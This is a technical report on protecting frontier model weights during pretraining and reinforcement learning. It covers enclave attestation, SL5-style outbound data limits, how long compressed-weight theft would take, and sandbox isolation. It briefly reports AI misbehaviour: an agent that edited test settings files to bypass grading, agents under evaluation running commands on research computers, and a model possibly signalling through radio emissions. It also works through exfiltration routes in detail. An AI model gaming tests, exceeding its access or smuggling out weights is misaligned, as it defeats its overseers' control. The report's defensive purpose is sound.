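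*Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (2026) takes a simpler approach for a simulated group of 49 vehicles, which agree on a shared secret before training. The group must be set up again whenever its membership changes. In the example of 10,000 servers, that would mean a new setup every 22 to 62 minutes. The scheme also assumes that no member is compromised, which may not hold in a sealed run.

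Some hardware makes it awkward to renew encryption keys even within one server. NVIDIA says in its 2025 release notes that to replace the keys in Hopper's eight-GPU confidential mode, the operator must shut down the virtual machine and start it again. Each encrypted transfer between the processor and a GPU uses up a number from a limited supply, and the program crashes when the supply runs out. A company serving a model can restart its machines one by one, but restarting one machine in a training run interrupts the other machines.

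### The largest systems so far

A coordinator can now attest a whole rack as one unit, where it could once attest only a single GPU. VentureBeat calls NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson presented NVIDIA's method for extending confidential computing across several machines. They described attesting "dozens" of processors, GPUs and switches as one system.

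Admitting machines in larger units means fewer admissions at the start. A run with 80,000 GPUs would need 10,000 admissions if each unit were an eight-GPU server, but only about 1,100 if each were a 72-GPU rack. But if one faulty part forces a whole rack to attest again, the failure takes 72 GPUs out of the run instead of eight.

No developer, cloud company or chipmaker appears to have publicly reported admitting thousands of machines to a single training run under attestation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that enclaves could in principle protect a model from pretraining onwards, but that inference is easier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for equivalent protection for fine-tuning and other work after pretraining. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but list as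 an open question whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time.

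## Closing the perimeter around a training run

Checking every machine doesn't guarantee that the weights stay inside, because an approved program may have a flaw and an approved employee may be dishonest. A developer can restrict what leaves the whole site as well. This can make stealing the weights over a network very slow, though it doesn't make them unreadable as sealing does. It suits pretraining better than serving, because pretraining doesn't have to send outputs to customers.

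### What a pretraining run sends out

During pretraining, staff need figures such as the loss, the size of the gradients and the number of failed machines. If the program reports 1,000 four-byte numbers at every 20-second step, it sends out 200 bytes a second.

A public service sends out far more data than a training run. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of a two-terabyte model. One image per user would raise the total to about 150 terabytes. A thief who has broken into the servers can hide stolen data among these answers.

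Developers can make it harder to smuggle weights out through a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme for checking outputs that aims to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Developers can also compress the answers. Text generally compresses better than weights, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), so a service that compresses its text can work under a stricter limit on outgoing data. Pretraining needs neither measure because it sends out no answers.

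Pretraining also allows more time to inspect data before it leaves the perimeter. Customers using a model expect an answer within seconds, but staff overseeing a training run could receive most progress figures an hour late, so a program or a person could check them first.

More data would leave the perimeter if staff wanted detailed readings from every machine. Ten numbers from each of 100,000 GPUs at every step would come to 200 kilobytes a second, a thousand times the earlier figure, so a program inside the perimeter would have to summarise them. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, may also need connections to outside tools.

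### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed published plan for such a perimeter is the SL5 draft standard, version 0.1. Thiergart and colleagues released it in March 2026 as members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI developers and data-centre companies. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists an update on 4 June 2026 that kept the same version number. The update did not change the rule on outbound data, which also appears separately as the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*.

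The draft covers attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is mainly intended for developers close to automating AI research. Such a developer may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the model could need protection from such attacks long before any release.

The plan has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. The inner zone, made up of the Weight Enclaves, contains every machine that works directly with protected weights.

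| | SL5 Network | Weight Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Offices, research systems and lower-risk models | Machines that train, run, fine-tune or examine protected models |
| Location | May cover several sites | One building each |
| Network connections | None to the outside; encrypted links between its own sites | A capped outbound flow to the SL5 Network; no direct link to another Weight Enclave |
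| Software | May include unreviewed experiments, in confined environments | Only tested and signed code |

A thief on the network would therefore have to get the weights out of the Weight Enclave and then out of the SL5 Network. The ban on unsigned code also prevents engineers from programming interactively inside a Weight Enclave, which is a considerable burden when they need to fix a run.

Hardware enforces the outbound limit, so the limit should hold even if an attacker takes over the software or nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a number. They propose that each developer set the limit based on the model's size and the attackers the developer expects, and regularly test whether data can escape.

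As the draft states, the limit assumes that the protected model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Developers can help keep this true by moving systems that use a lot of data inside the Weight Enclave or by sending out only summaries. For example, when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the system can remove the reasoning and send only the answer.

Several other rules cover ways around the network:

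- Weight Enclave machines that process protected models need shielded racks, which weaken radio emissions by a factor of 10 billion across most of the relevant frequencies. An attacker could otherwise learn secrets from those emissions, and an advanced model might even use them to send messages.
- Secure areas may not contain wireless devices. Cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of these areas must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted.
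- New training data must wait in a separate staging area while software screens it for hidden attacks. People review anything suspicious. The draft acknowledges that no known screening method reliably stops a sophisticated attacker.

The outbound limit does not stop a person from walking out with a disk, so the draft relies on guarded entrances and its rules for vetted staff working in pairs.

According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. Official US advice is less strict. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and watching for channels that could be used to copy weights. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways as an option for some high-security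 data centres.

### How long a theft would take

The shortest possible time for a network theft is the size of the stolen data divided by the outbound limit:

*time* = *size* / *limit*

At a limit of 1 megabyte a second, stealing a two-terabyte model takes about 23 days. If the thief first compresses it sixteenfold, to 125 gigabytes, the theft takes about 35 hours. The table compares this limit with two stricter ones. The middle column uses the limit RAND proposed in 2024 for an isolated network, 50 gigabytes a month, which averages about 19 kilobytes a second.

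| Stolen copy of a trillion-weight model | Size | 1 megabyte a second | 50 gigabytes a month | 1 kilobyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per weight | 2 TB | 23 days | 3 years 4 months | 63 years |
| Compressed 4 times | 500 GB | 6 days | 10 months | 16 years |
| Compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 35 hours | 2.5 months | 4 years |
| Compressed 160 times | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | About a week | 5 months |

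These times assume the thief can use the whole allowance. Legitimate traffic would take up part of it, and a careful thief would probably use less to avoid attention.

A longer theft also gives the defenders more time to notice it. If they have a chance *p* of discovering the theft on each day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for *T* days is

(1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p* is 10 percent, a 23-day theft goes unnoticed 9 percent of the time and a 35-hour theft 86 percent of the time. The formula assumes the same chance of detection every day, although a thief who sends more data per day is presumably easier to spot.

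A limit of 1 megabyte a second therefore gives weak protection against a thief who compresses well. Pretraining could use a much stricter limit of 1 kilobyte a second, since the basic progress figures need only 200 bytes a second. Over a 90-day run, that limit would let out less than 8 gigabytes, too little for even the smallest copy in the table. A public service that sends terabytes of text a day could not operate under it.

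The limit has to stay in place after training ends. If the finished model remains on the same machines for years, a thief has that long to copy it.

### How far a thief can compress a model

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, typically by a factor of up to about four. They stop there because the compressed model still has to answer requests quickly and well. A thief can compress the model more aggressively and repair the damage with further training after the theft. Brown and colleagues tested how much difference this makes.

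The main reported result is compression of more than sixteenfold relative to the original 16-bit weights, so the additional gain over a model already compressed fourfold for serving is only about fourfold.

The evidence for sixteenfold compression comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers reduced it to 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to fourteenfold compression, and then repaired it with further training. It scored 54.9 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. A model with seven billion weights lost more, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, or roughly elevenfold compression, although it received far less repair training.

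Brown and colleagues also suggest that much larger models might be compressible by a factor of 100 or more. They infer this from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked. The 160-fold row in the table above is therefore speculative. Sixteenfold compression is a sensible assumption for planning a defence, though nobody has shown that it applies to a frontier model.

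The study tested three ways to protect the weights themselves:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training increased the size of the compressed copy by only 3 to 10 percent. At best, that would add about three and a half hours to a 35-hour theft.
- **Changing the weights regularly.** The owner rearranges the numbers without altering the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. A thief can at least partly undo this.
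- **Marking the weights.** The owner hides a short code in them that records when and where a copy was made. Adding the code to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived a modest amount of further training.

Brown and colleagues favour marking because it takes few resources and is fairly robust, but they did not test it against a thief who deliberately tries to remove the code. Marking also doesn't prevent theft. For a training run, its main use would be to identify which checkpoint leaked.

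### Weights that change during a theft

Training changes the weights at every step, even without any special defence. At 20 seconds per step, a run takes about 6,250 steps during a 35-hour theft and 100,000 during a 23-day one. If a thief copies the live weights piece by piece, the first pieces come from a much earlier version of the model than the last. The tables of weights in a model develop together, so mixing versions can make the copy work badly.

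The damage to the stolen copy would be greatest early in the run, when the weights change quickly. Near the end, when developers usually make the weight updates smaller, the versions of the weights may be similar enough for the thief to repair the copy with further training. The thief could also send some pieces again, though this would make the theft take longer.

Deliberately rearranging the weights makes even neighbouring versions look different. Brown and colleagues restored one rearranged layer of a small model with very little training, but restoring the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief. The defence is easier to use in serving than in training, where the program would also have to rearrange the optimizer state. Some rearrangements blend weights together, and Adam's average of squared gradients doesn't contain enough information to be converted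 exactly for the blended weights.

A stored checkpoint defeats both forms of protection, because it doesn't change while the thief copies it. If the developer saves one every 33 minutes, as Meta does, and keeps only the last three, each is deleted after about 100 minutes, too soon for a thief who needs 35 hours to copy it. But a thief could use an archived checkpoint or save a private copy on spare disks inside the perimeter. A two-terabyte copy spread over 1,000 servers would take up only 2 gigabytes on each.

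The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* advises operators to treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strong access controls. Encrypting checkpoints inside the accelerators would protect them better and also stop a thief from shrinking the files first, because well-encrypted data does not compress. If outbound transfers were limited to 1 megabyte a second, stealing two terabytes of encrypted weights would take 23 days.

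Under a strict limit on outbound data, a thief copying a single checkpoint must choose an early one to finish before training ends. At 50 gigabytes a month, a copy compressed sixteenfold takes about 75 days to remove, so in a 90-day run the thief would have to start with the checkpoint from day 15, which contains only a sixth of the training. A thief who waits for a better checkpoint will still be removing it after the run ends, so the defender has this advantage only during training.

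### Training across several sites

The perimeter is hardest to maintain when one building cannot hold the whole run. Guo and Tomlinson explain that developers spread training over several data centres to get around limits on power and cooling at a single site. Their example is Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train a model together in nearly real time.

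If two sites train a trillion-weight model together and add up their gradients at every step, each sends about 2 terabytes every 20 seconds. That is 100 gigabytes a second, or 100,000 times an outbound limit of 1 megabyte a second. Such a limit relies on legitimate traffic being much smaller than the model, but here the legitimate traffic at every step is as large as the model.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic on the long connections or insert themselves between two sites and alter it. They also say that connecting data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure. Dedicated cables reduce this risk but still run for long distances outside guarded buildings.

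The SL5 draft allows encrypted links between sites in the wider SL5 Network. Each link must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether even several such devices can protect a long-distance connection against the most capable states, and ask other experts to help settle the question. They also acknowledge that their rules for Weight Enclaves may make training across several sites infeasible.

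A developer following the draft would therefore have to fit the whole run into one building or find a way for sites to cooperate while exchanging very little data.

### Training methods that synchronise rarely

Sites can reduce the traffic by each training their own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results. In a method called DiLoCo, each site calculates the change in its weights since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, use the average to update a shared model, and continue training from there. Exchanging data every *H* steps instead of every step cuts the total traffic by a factor of *H*.

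Google DeepMind and Google Research extended this method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Their version divides the accelerators into groups that send parts of the model to a central coordinator. The coordinator doesn't wait for every group, so a failure in one no longer stops the others. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, the share of computing time spent on useful work rose from 40 percent with one group to 86 percent with 16. The researchers report that the resulting models perform about as well as conventionally trained ones.

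The sites can also send less precise numbers. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long fibre-optic links to see how much precision the updates need. On a tiny model with 22,000 weights, using 5 bits per value raised the final error by 0.4 percent, and using 4 bits raised it by 1.8 percent. In longer runs, a correction that kept all the copies synchronized removed this extra error. Using 1 bit per value worked early in training on a language model with 70 million weights, but failed on the tiny model once training had converged. Reddy concludes that training needs between 1 and 5 bits per value.

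The table applies these ideas to a trillion-weight model with 20-second steps. It counts what one site sends and ignores the small amount of extra data that the compressed formats need.

| How often the sites exchange data | Bits per value | Data sent each time | Average rate needed | Multiple of 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 | 2 TB | 100 GB a second | 100,000 |
| Every 50 steps | 16 | 2 TB | 2 GB a second | 2,000 |
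| Every 50 steps | 4 | 500 GB | 500 MB a second | 500 |
| Every 50 steps | 1 | 125 GB | 125 MB a second | 125 |
| Once a day (4,320 steps) | 4 | 500 GB | 5.8 MB a second | 5.8 |
| Once a day (4,320 steps) | 1 | 125 GB | 1.4 MB a second | 1.4 |

Even a daily exchange at 1 bit per value slightly exceeds the limit. To stay within it at 4 bits, the sites could exchange updates only about every six days, or about 15 times in a 90-day run. Each site would train alone for about 25,000 steps between exchanges, whereas Reddy tested intervals of 8 and 50 steps. Models trained separately for that long may differ too much for their average to be useful. Sending the update in small pieces would avoid bursts of traffic but not reduce the total.

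An update contains one value for every weight, so at 1 bit per value it takes up 125 gigabytes, exactly as much as the whole model compressed sixteenfold. Raising the limit to let out one such update a day would therefore also let a thief take out one compressed copy of the model a day. In Google's version, the groups send actual weights to the coordinator, so a thief who could decrypt that traffic would not need to rebuild the model from changes.

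Synchronising rarely can still help within one building. It would let several groups of accelerators in the same Weight Enclave work mostly independently, which would limit the effects of a failure without anything crossing the perimeter.

### Carrying updates on disks

Thiergart and colleagues require transfers above the outbound limit to use encrypted physical media, such as disks, with suitable protection in transit. As a speculative example, they describe reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day on such media.

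Disks can carry enough data between enclaves. One two-terabyte disk a day carries as much as a constant 23 megabytes a second, and it could hold a full 16-bit update for a trillion-weight model. The sending enclave would have to encrypt the disk with a key that only the receiving enclave can obtain, so that a courier could not read the update or alter it unnoticed.

Delay is harder to deal with. A site would take 4,320 steps between daily exchanges, and more while the disks were in transit. Earlier work on DiLoCo, which Google's researchers cite, found that updates can arrive a few steps late with little loss of quality, but a day's delay is thousands of steps. Some disks would also miss an exchange. In Reddy's simulation of the 22,000-weight model, missing a tenth of the exchanges raised the final error by about 2 to 4 percent. When sites missed more exchanges than that, long gaps did more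 harm than short ones.

If four sites each sent a disk every day to a coordinator in a fifth building and received one back, a 90-day run would need 720 deliveries. A thief who obtained one of these disks and its key would immediately bypass the outbound limit.

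## Reinforcement learning, where training contains serving

Pretraining can work behind a tight limit on outbound data because it reads prepared data and sends out little besides progress figures. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, trains the model on its own attempts at tasks, so the developer has to run the model at large scale while still changing it. *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think*, a post by the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, explains that pretraining needs only a trainer, whereas reinforcement learning also needs a fleet of samplers. A sampler does the work of an inference server, but its weights are unreleased and change throughout the run.

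### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe the cycle at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With the transfer of weights added, it runs as follows:

1. The trainer updates the weights and sends the new version to the samplers.
2. The samplers run the model on tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program. The model writes commands, and a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) runs them and returns the results. One attempt may take many rounds.
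3. A grader scores each attempt. For programming it usually runs tests, and for conversation it may be another model that rates the answer.
4. The scored attempts go back to the trainer, which calculates a gradient that makes successful attempts more likely.

*NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attempts take up over 70 percent of a run. It cites a measurement for Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model, in which the attempts took 12,202 seconds, or 87 percent of a step. That step lasted nearly four hours, compared with about 20 seconds for a pretraining step at Meta. Samplers can wait for new weights between steps or carry on with a version that is a few steps old. Carrying on wastes less computing time but keeps several versions of the model in use at once.

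### Copies and transfers

Most published systems send out new weights after every step, though Fireworks AI's documentation also describes sending them every ten steps. Each group of samplers needs its own complete copy. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sent Kimi K2 from 256 training GPUs to 128 sampling GPUs in four groups of 32. Each training GPU wrote its share directly into the sampling GPUs' memory. The transfer took about 1.2 seconds, compared with 10 to 100 seconds in earlier systems for models of similar size. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sent 260 gigabytes to six groups of samplers in 15 to 18 seconds, and spent most of that time gathering, converting and loading the weights.

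Over longer distances, the network becomes the bottleneck. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a run spread across several regions in which sending 62 gigabytes took 14 minutes on average.

Developers can avoid most of this traffic by sending only the weights that changed. Reinforcement learning changes weights in very small steps, most of which disappear when the program rounds the master weights to make the working copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one step on a model with 30 billion weights, over 99 percent of the 32-bit master weights changed, but only 0.6 percent of the 16-bit working weights did. In an 8-bit format, 0.07 percent changed.

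The update has to give both the position and the new value of each changed weight, so its size is

*size* = *share changed* × *number of weights* × *bytes per change*

Hu and colleagues use 6 bytes for each changed weight in a plain format and about 3.2 bytes after lossless compression. A 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes, so the plain format saves nothing once a third of the weights have changed.

The coding company Cursor used this method to train Composer 2, a trillion-weight model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer uploaded the differences to shared cloud storage after every step. Sampling clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the weights, with no direct connection to the training cluster. Each update was "a handful of gigabytes", according to the report. Fireworks AI measured an average difference of 22 gigabytes in a sample set-up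 where a full copy was about 1,100 gigabytes.

| Source | What the trainer sent | Connection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licker and colleagues | Full 8-bit copy, one trillion weights | Fast cluster network | 1.2 seconds |
| *FlashNext-RL* | Full 16-bit copy, 260 GB | Fast cluster network | 15–18 seconds |
| Hu and colleagues | Full copy, 1,342 GB | Slow network, projected | Nearly 5 minutes |
| Hu and colleagues | Differences, 31 GB | Slow network, projected | 10.5 seconds |
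| *NeMo-DCR* | Full copy, one trillion weights | Two cloud regions | 87.5 minutes |
| *NeMo-DCR* | Differences, one trillion weights | Two cloud regions | 2.5–5 minutes |
| Fireworks AI | Differences, 22 GB | Clusters around the world | A few minutes |

### A trillion-weight example

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion 16-bit weights for 30 days and sends new weights to 40 groups of samplers every four hours, or 180 times. Suppose also that 1 percent of the weights change between updates.

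| | Full 16-bit copy | Full 8-bit copy | Differences, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one update | 2 TB | 1 TB | 32 GB |
| Sent to all 40 groups | 80 TB | 40 TB | 1.3 TB |
| Sent over the whole run | 14,400 TB | 7,200 TB | 230 TB |
| Time for one update to cross an outbound limit of 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 12 days | 9 hours |

At least 41 complete copies of the model are in use at any time, one in the trainer and 40 in the samplers. With 32 accelerators per copy, the samplers alone would need 1,280 accelerators, all computing with readable weights.

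Low-precision copies are quicker to send but easier to steal. An 8-bit copy is half the size of a 16-bit one and already works, so a thief does not have to compress or repair it. Composer 2 used a 4-bit format for part of its calculations. If a developer stored every weight that way, a trillion-weight model would take up half a terabyte, the same as a 16-bit copy that a thief had compressed fourfold.

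A thief needs an earlier copy of the model to use the differences, as with gradients in pretraining. Keeping that copy up to date is much easier here, because each update is 32 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes and arrives every few hours instead of every 20 seconds. Fireworks AI also still sends a full copy at regular intervals. It reports that its method cut traffic by 94 percent over 50 steps, which suggests that it sent about two full copies in that time.

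Calculating the differences can require another copy of the weights. The *NeMo-DCR* software keeps the previous version in the trainer's host memory and compares it with the new one. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs the old values instead of storing them. A sealed run would have to protect any stored copy too.

### Sealing the transfer

A sealed trainer has to send its weights to other machines, so it can't follow the simple serving rule that weights never leave the enclave. It could instead encrypt each update for samplers that have passed attestation. The trainer's enclave would need to calculate and compress the changes in the weights before encrypting them.

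The software that prepares the weights has to convert them as well as copy them. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) explains that trainers and samplers divide, order and round the same weights differently, because each layout suits a different kind of calculation. The conversion software therefore has to read the weights, so every change to it needs an audit. In the same paper, a coding agent connected the transfer software to two training systems without manual guidance. This saves engineers' time, but in a sealed run someone would still have to check the agent's code before it handled the weights.

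Each update also needs an authentication tag that covers its version number, because a difference works only on the version it was calculated from. Some systems send a pattern showing which bits to flip, and applying the same pattern twice restores the old values. An attacker could therefore corrupt a sampler by replaying an encrypted update, even without reading it. An example in Fireworks AI's documentation uses the Adler-32 checksum, which catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes, since an attacker can calculate a new checksum for an altered file. According to the documentation, developers can also set a deletion time for sampler copies, but there is none by default.

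Encryption should slow these transfers much less than it slows the constant exchange of gradients. In Licker and colleagues' layout, each sampling GPU receives about 31 gigabytes of 8-bit weights. Even on the slow path through the main processor, at about 10 gigabytes a second, this would take about 3 seconds, which is negligible in a four-hour step and only 1 percent of a five-minute one. Delays matter more in runs with frequent updates. In one production workload described in *WeightBridge*, GPUs stood idle for up to 27 percent of the run waiting for weights.

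### Samplers on other hardware and at other sites

Samplers are easier to seal than the trainer. As in sealed serving, they can run a program that takes in weights and never sends them out, and one failed sampler does not stop the others. But the *NeMo-DCR* software can restore a failed sampler by copying the weights from a working one, so its samplers can also send weights out. A stricter design would make the new sampler fetch an encrypted copy from storage.

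The weights are only as secure as they are on the least protected group of samplers, and developers often run samplers on different equipment from the trainer. The *NeMo-DCR* tests used 32 newer GB300 GPUs for training and 64 H100s in another cloud region for sampling. The H100's direct links to other GPUs are unencrypted, so someone tapping those links might be able to copy the weights while a sampler loads them.

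Sampling can also expose the weights to more companies. Fireworks AI ran the samplers for Cursor's Composer 2, so the weights were on machines that Cursor didn't manage. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), one fleet of inference machines handles reinforcement learning, evaluations, internal work and customers' requests. A developer who shares a fleet this way loses one of the main security advantages of training, which is that outsiders don't need to reach the machines.

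Thiergart and colleagues would require all these samplers to be inside Weight Enclaves, so a distant group of samplers would need to receive its updates on encrypted disks. This is more practical than carrying pretraining updates on disks, because a disk that takes a day to arrive is six steps late when each step takes four hours, but thousands of steps late in pretraining. Fireworks AI describes it as normal for samplers to be a few steps behind, although the training method has to tolerate the delay.

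An outbound limit of 1 megabyte a second is too low for sending the differences over the network, because an update of 32 gigabytes every four hours needs an average of 2.2 megabytes a second. A limit high enough for these updates would let a thief remove a model compressed sixteenfold in about 16 hours.

### Keeping tools away from the weights

Sandboxes run whatever code the model writes, and some tasks need the internet. DeepSeek's platform supports more than 380,000 sandboxes at once. Composer 2's sandboxes ran on a platform that manages hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster. That platform sends all their internet traffic through a proxy that checks each request against a set of rules. A developer cannot audit the code in these sandboxes before it runs, so the sandboxes should not share machines or an open network with the weights.

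After OpenAI agents under evaluation ran commands on the company's research computers in July 2026, the company began adding more isolated sandboxes and tightening access to model weights, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Huang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek already separates its trusted GPU servers from its sandboxes. All communication between them must pass through a single service. When its own machines are busy, DeepSeek moves some sandboxes to rented cloud machines, without having to send any weights there.

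Amazon's arrangement, described in *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is less strict. Its sandboxes run on ordinary processors in the training cluster itself and share an operating-system kernel with other programs. *Sandman* does not claim that this would stop a malicious program on the same machine. In one check of an earlier version, an unrelated program in the cluster could run commands inside the sandboxes. In another, all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could reach it, because the software had not installed the block. Amazon has since fixed both faults, but they show that a developer needs to test the separation as well as configure it.

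A sealed run could put the trainer and samplers in a protected zone and the tools in a separate zone without weights. The samplers would send only the tokens of each command to the tool zone, through a gateway that checks their format and limits their rate. Results would come back as text. Any connection to the internet would start from the tool zone. The SL5 draft similarly places research experiments run by AI models in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves.

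The trainer learns from the whole attempt, including the model's reasoning, so that record should travel directly from the samplers to the trainer inside the protected zone. For Composer 2, the samplers also returned a list of which experts (the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model) had processed each token, so that the trainer could use the same ones. If a model uses 8 experts in each of 60 layers, the list adds 480 numbers per token. The tools need the model's commands, but not its reasoning or the list of experts.

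Even if each of 380,000 sandboxes received only 1 kilobyte of commands a minute, the samplers would send out 6.3 megabytes a second. Amazon's peak of 11,858 sandboxes would need about 0.2 megabytes a second, which is still a thousand times the rate needed to report a pretraining run's basic progress figures. A thief who controlled the samplers could hide pieces of the weights in those commands and use a sandbox's internet connection to send them on. If the thief used all of that bandwidth, removing a 125-gigabyte copy would take about five and a half hours at the higher rate and a week at the lower one.

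Cutting the sandboxes off from the internet would close that route, and many programming tasks would still work. When Yan and colleagues checked 500 known correct solutions to programming tasks, blocking outgoing traffic changed the test result for 11. Tasks such as web research would need either stored copies of the pages or a model whose theft would matter less.

The grader also needs protection. A test program doesn't need the weights, but anyone who alters it can change what the model learns. Amazon runs the tests in a separate sandbox and leaves out any changes the model made to test settings files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. If the grader is a valuable model, it belongs in the protected zone with the samplers.

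## Debugging and changing code inside a sealed run

Software can check the machines in a sealed training run and limit the data that leaves them, but people still have to diagnose failures and change the training code. Some of their usual debugging tools copy a machine's memory, including any weights in it. For inference, engineers can debug first with a model whose weights aren't sensitive, but a training fault may appear only in the real run.

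### What engineers do when a run fails

Staff watch the loss and the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient:

*norm* = √(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *g*ₙ²)

This reduces a trillion gradient values to one number. ByteDance's monitoring software treats a fivefold jump in either figure as a sign of a fault, according to Wan and colleagues. It also checks for NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity.

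A NaN often starts with an overflow. The 16-bit format FP16 can hold numbers up to 65,504. Anything much larger becomes infinity, and a later calculation can turn that into a NaN. Adding a NaN to any number gives a NaN, so one bad value in one machine's gradient reaches every accelerator at the next all-reduce. To find the source, engineers can have the program check each layer's output in order and report the first one that contains an infinity or a NaN.

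ByteDance automates much of the search for the cause of a NaN:

1. The system runs standard tests on the GPUs and the network.
2. Every machine loads the same reference model with preset weights and runs one training step on the same input. The system removes any machine that gives a wrong result, even by one bit.
3. If all the machines agree, the system restarts the run in case the fault was temporary.
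4. If the fault returns, the system goes back to an earlier version of the code.
5. If that fails too, the system reruns a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines.

The last step needs only two rounds. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is faulty. The system first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group containing 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by their remainder after division by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, which identifies machine 13 as the only one in both failing groups. Recovering from a NaN took 71 minutes on average, compared with under two minutes for every other type of fault that Wan and colleagues timed.

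When a job freezes, engineers compare stack traces, which list the functions each process is in the middle of running. Most healthy machines show the same list, so a different list points to the problem. In one frozen evaluation at ByteDance, the traces led engineers to a group of six machines. After several days of tests, they found defective GPU cores in two of the machines.

Engineers need other tools to diagnose slow steps. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a monitor that timed important parts of the code on every machine. Its timings showed that about 0.5 percent of machines were much slower than the rest, although tests of single GPUs had found no clear difference. A profiler records far more detail, including every function call and thousands of hardware readings a second. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts a profiler's output at about 100 megabytes per GPU per second, so 10,000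 GPUs would produce a terabyte every second.

### Chips that make silent errors

Faulty chips can also cause silent data corruption, which means errors that go unreported. Evaluations have found such errors at Meta. Guo and Tomlinson attribute part of the problem to defective chips that pass the manufacturer's tests. In training, the all-reduce spreads the effect of one wrong gradient to the weights on every machine, which makes the faulty chip hard to find.

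*TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate from Google's Gemini team that silent data corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. At that rate, it would affect a 90-day run roughly 6 to 13 times. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of cases at ByteDance, and one fault that appeared only with certain number formats took more than eight hours of testing to trace.

The size of an initial error doesn't reliably predict how much damage it will do. According to *TrainSDC*, some large errors fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and do lasting harm. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) deliberately introduced faults into training and tested a simple remedy, in which software flags a suspicious update and recomputes the latest step. This suits a sealed run because nobody needs to look at the weights.

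### What each tool reveals

The table estimates what these tools would send out from a run on 10,000 GPUs with eight GPUs per machine. It assumes a 32-byte fingerprint per machine for the reference test and a kilobyte of text per stack trace.

| Tool | Output | Amount | Does it reveal weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient norm | Two numbers per step | 8 bytes per step | No |
| Overflow check | Number of the first faulty layer | A few bytes per fault | No |
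| Reference-model test | A fingerprint of each machine's result | 40 KB | No, the test uses preset weights |
| Stack traces | Names of running functions | 10 MB | Not normally |
| Summary of a profile | Three numbers per function, with its name | 300 MB | Not normally |
| Full 20-second profile | Function calls and hardware readings | 30 TB | Not normally, but it could hide several copies of the model |
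| Memory dump | Everything in memory at that moment | Up to 288 GB per GPU on NVIDIA's newest racks | Yes |

Engineers don't need to see the weights to use most of the routine tools. In 19 large ByteDance runs, removing a machine resolved 33 percent of failures, a simple restart 23 percent and a return to older code 9 percent. Only about 1 percent needed the group test. Software inside the enclaves could carry out all of these steps and report only the results.

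### What an enclave switches off

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that an enclave's ban on outside debugging tools must also cover memory dumps and performance counters on the accelerator, because an attacker could use them to get around the protection. The training program can still time its own functions, record stack traces and check its layers, if engineers built these features in before the code was approved.

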